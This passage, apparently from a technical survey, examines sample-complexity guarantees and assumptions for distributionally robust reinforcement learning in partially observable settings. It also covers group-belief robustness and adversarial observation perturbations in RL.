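With a T-type set of radius 0.1 in total variation, the probability of an alarm lies between 0.4 and 0.6 at the first inspection, and between 0.58 and 0.78 after one alarm. Nature chooses separately after every history. If we treat the history as the state, this is an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, so the robust Bellman equation holds again and the agent doesn't need to randomise. The disadvantages are that each history needs its own equation and that nature can vary the probabilities in ways that no alarm with fixed error rates could produce.

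A P-type set gives nature a single budget for the whole run, so its choices at different steps can no longer be treated separately. Huang and colleagues derive a dual problem that they describe as more practical to implement. But with relative entropy, the dual has one variable for every sequence of actions, which means more than a billion variables for three actions and 20 steps.

### A pessimistic value estimate

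The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a low-rank model to the records by maximum likelihood.
2. Discard the runs that are extremely improbable under the fitted model. With high probability, a fixed share of the data remains.
3. Compute a penalty for each history. If ψₕ is the vector of core-test probabilities after step h, the penalty is α √( Σₕ ψₕᵀ Uₕ⁻¹ ψₕ ), capped at 1. The matrix Uₕ is λI plus the sum of ψψᵀ over the recorded histories, where α and λ are constants.
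4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value around the fitted model, minus a multiple of its expected penalty.

The penalty is small where the records contain many histories with similar predictions, and large where they contain few. The penalty protects against errors in estimating the nominal system, while the uncertainty set protects against differences between that system and the one the agent will act in. With high probability, the quantity in step 4 is a lower bound on the true robust value of every policy.

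### How much data the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's robust value falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C₀ F √(K/N), where C₀ = [ H² Q √(kdβ) / (ιc²) ] × ( √k + Q√H / c ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, H | Number of recorded runs and steps per run |
| k, d | Rank and number of core tests |
| Q | Number of different action sequences in the core tests |
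| ι | Lowest probability, after any history, that the recorded policy carries out one of these sequences |
| c | Conditioning: errors in the core-test probabilities grow by a factor of at most 1/c in longer predictions |
| β | A term that grows with the logarithm of the number of models to tell apart and with log(1/δ) |
| K | Coverage: how poorly the records cover the predictions that arise under the best robust policy |
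| F | A factor that depends on the uncertainty set |

Halving the permitted shortfall therefore takes four times as much data. With the paper's bound on β for finite sets of actions and observations, the required number of runs grows roughly as the eighth power of the horizon H, so doubling H takes about 256 times as many runs, even if the other quantities stay the same.

The factor F in total variation is 1 for P-type sets and R for T-type sets. R is the largest ratio of a history's probability under a model in the set to its probability under the nominal model. Relative entropy adds another factor, which for P-type sets is 3e^(1/η), where η is a lower bound on the dual variables. At η = 0.1, this additional factor is about 66,000.

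### The assumptions that carry the result

The theorem requires a nominal system of low rank, core tests that the agent knows in advance, and good conditioning. Conditioning is poor if the observations barely distinguish the states. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.51 if a machine is worn and 0.49 if it is not. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probability of an alarm then changes the implied belief that the machine is worn by 0.5. With the nominal alarm, the same error changes it by less than 0.02.

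The paper relaxes the coverage condition more than any other. The 2023 paper requires a bound on how much more likely each history is under the target policy than under the recorded one. If the recorded policy picked among three actions at random for 20 steps, a deterministic target policy can make a history 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely. K compares only the core-test probabilities, which are two numbers for the machine, so data on one history can provide coverage for another with similar predictions. But K is infinite if the engineer never inspected a machine, because the predicted alarm probability then stayed at 0.5 throughout the records. Huang and colleagues argue only informally that K is likely to be moderate when the recorded policy is good.

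R is a more serious problem. Suppose each reading is an alarm with probability 0.5 under the nominal model, and nature can raise this to 0.6. A run of 20 alarms then becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely. The required data grow with the square of R, so the bound requires about 1,500 times as many runs. With 40 readings, it requires about two million times as many. Whenever there are at least two possible observations, one of them has a probability of at most 0.5, so R grows exponentially with the horizon for any fixed radius. The paper suggests that R is probably small for relative entropy because the average logarithm of the ratio is at most the radius times the number of steps. In this example, that limit is only about 0.4 for 20 readings, even though the logarithm of R is about 3.6. If the nominal model gives zero probability to an observation that nature can produce, R is infinite.

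A second algorithm drops the low-rank assumption. It considers every model that fits the records nearly as well as the best one, and picks the policy whose worst robust value across them is highest. Huang and colleagues conclude that it uses data more efficiently, but its coverage condition depends on the squared ratio between the probabilities of whole histories. For the random recorded policy with three actions, the coverage coefficient is about five billion after 20 steps. The algorithm is therefore more efficient only if the recorded policy already resembles the target.

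Both theorems concern the number of samples rather than computing time. The algorithms must optimise over all history-dependent policies. The main text reports no experiments.

### The price of robustness when the state is visible

Robust MDPs need much weaker assumptions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound for discounted problems with S states, A actions and total-variation sets of radius σ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best robust value is

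- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if σ is at most about 1 − γ, the same as for an ordinary MDP,
- SA / ((1 − γ)²σε²) if σ is larger.

With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the robust problem needs about a fifth as many samples as the ordinary one. The bound contains no coverage or conditioning constants and no counterpart to R, partly because the learner can sample any state and action from a simulator instead of relying on old records. Comparing the two bounds directly would therefore exaggerate how many more samples hidden states require.

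Robustness does not always reduce the amount of data needed, even when the state is fully observed. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound on the data needed under long-run average reward. The bound has an extra term for robustness, and the paper attributes the contrast with discounted problems to how each setting specifies its uncertainty sets. For uncertainty sets defined by relative entropy, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, 2026) tightens earlier bounds that depended heavily on the smallest positive transition probability.

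### Uncertain beliefs about groups of tasks

An earlier approach assumes much more knowledge of the possible models and focuses on errors in the belief. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem in which each episode begins with a random draw of a group z, then of a task m from that group with probability μ_z(m). Both stay fixed for the whole episode. The agent sees the physical state s but neither the group nor the task, so the problem is a special kind of POMDP.

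The agent keeps a belief b about the group, and nature may replace it with any belief b̂ within a distance ξ. The Bellman equation is

V(b,s) = max over π of min over b̂ of Σ_z b̂(z) Σₘ μ_z(m) E[ rₘ + γ V(b′,s′) ],

where π may randomise over actions. Nature chooses separately for each belief, and value iteration converges as usual.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tasks and a single decision. A safe action always earns 5. A risky action earns 22 in task 1 and nothing in task 2. There are two groups of tasks, which the agent considers equally likely. Task 1 makes up 80% of the first group, and the second group contains only task 2.

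| What nature chooses | Worst case for the risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the group, within 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 22 = 5.28 | Risky |
| Belief about the task, within 0.2 | 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 | Safe |
| The group itself | 0 | Safe |
| The task itself | 0 | Safe |

They prove that the group-belief version never has a lower value than the other three, because nature has less freedom. Moving 0.2 of the belief from one group to the other changes the probability of task 1 by only 0.16, and a task-level set of radius 0.16 would also give 5.28. The method also relies on the proportions within each group. If task 1 made up only 70% of the first group, the worst case for the risky action would be 4.62, and the safe action would be better.

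### Training neural networks against the worst belief

For larger problems, Xu and colleagues train neural networks that take the state and the belief as input. During training, they use a gradient search to look for the belief in the ambiguity set with the lowest estimated value. Two of their three algorithms use that value as the training target, and the third uses it to lower the estimated advantage of actions that are sensitive to errors in the belief.

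The algorithms were tested on three problems: a lunar lander whose side engines may be swapped, a running robot with one of six joints disabled, and a football attack against different types of defender. The robot problem has 18 tasks in six groups, and the other two each have four tasks in two groups. On all three problems, training against group beliefs reached a higher average return over five runs than training against task beliefs, which was unstable for the lander and the robot.

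With noise added to the beliefs, the group-level policies were consistently more robust than the alternatives in the football and robot problems. The lander results varied too widely to rank the methods as clearly. For the robot, enlarging the ambiguity set up to a radius of 0.2 improved robustness, but training easily became unstable at a radius of 0.25 or more. Task-level training was already unstable at 0.05.

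In these tests, the simulator generated the evidence for the belief update from the true group, sometimes substituting a random group, so the results don't show that an agent can recognise the group from its own experience. The scores are average returns at each noise level, whereas *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) defines robustness by worst-case performance. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to the networks because it assumes an exact minimum over beliefs at every step.

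### Recent work on corrupted or missing observations

Two methods from 2026 train against an adversary that interferes with what the agent observes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) introduces one of them, Advis, which estimates a policy's worst-case return under perturbed inputs using only the runs already collected during ordinary training. It needs no auxiliary networks. In tests against a large population of adversaries, Advis achieved the highest worst-case returns on the benchmarks used, but these results do not bound its return against every possible adversary.

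In *Admissable* (2026), the adversary hides one feature of the observation. On three simulated robot-control problems, training against this adversary gave better results than training with randomly missing features, and the benefit was larger when the agent observed more features.

Hiding a feature, or masking, is a simple form of partial observability. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) criticises the field for testing most algorithms only on masking or Gaussian noise, which don't represent problems such as blocked views or an opponent's unknown intentions.

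Distributional reinforcement learning, despite its similar name to distributionally robust methods, describes how much the return varies under one model, not how the return would change if the model were wrong. Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty*, extend it to POMDPs by generalising alpha-vectors to describe the whole distribution of a plan's return.
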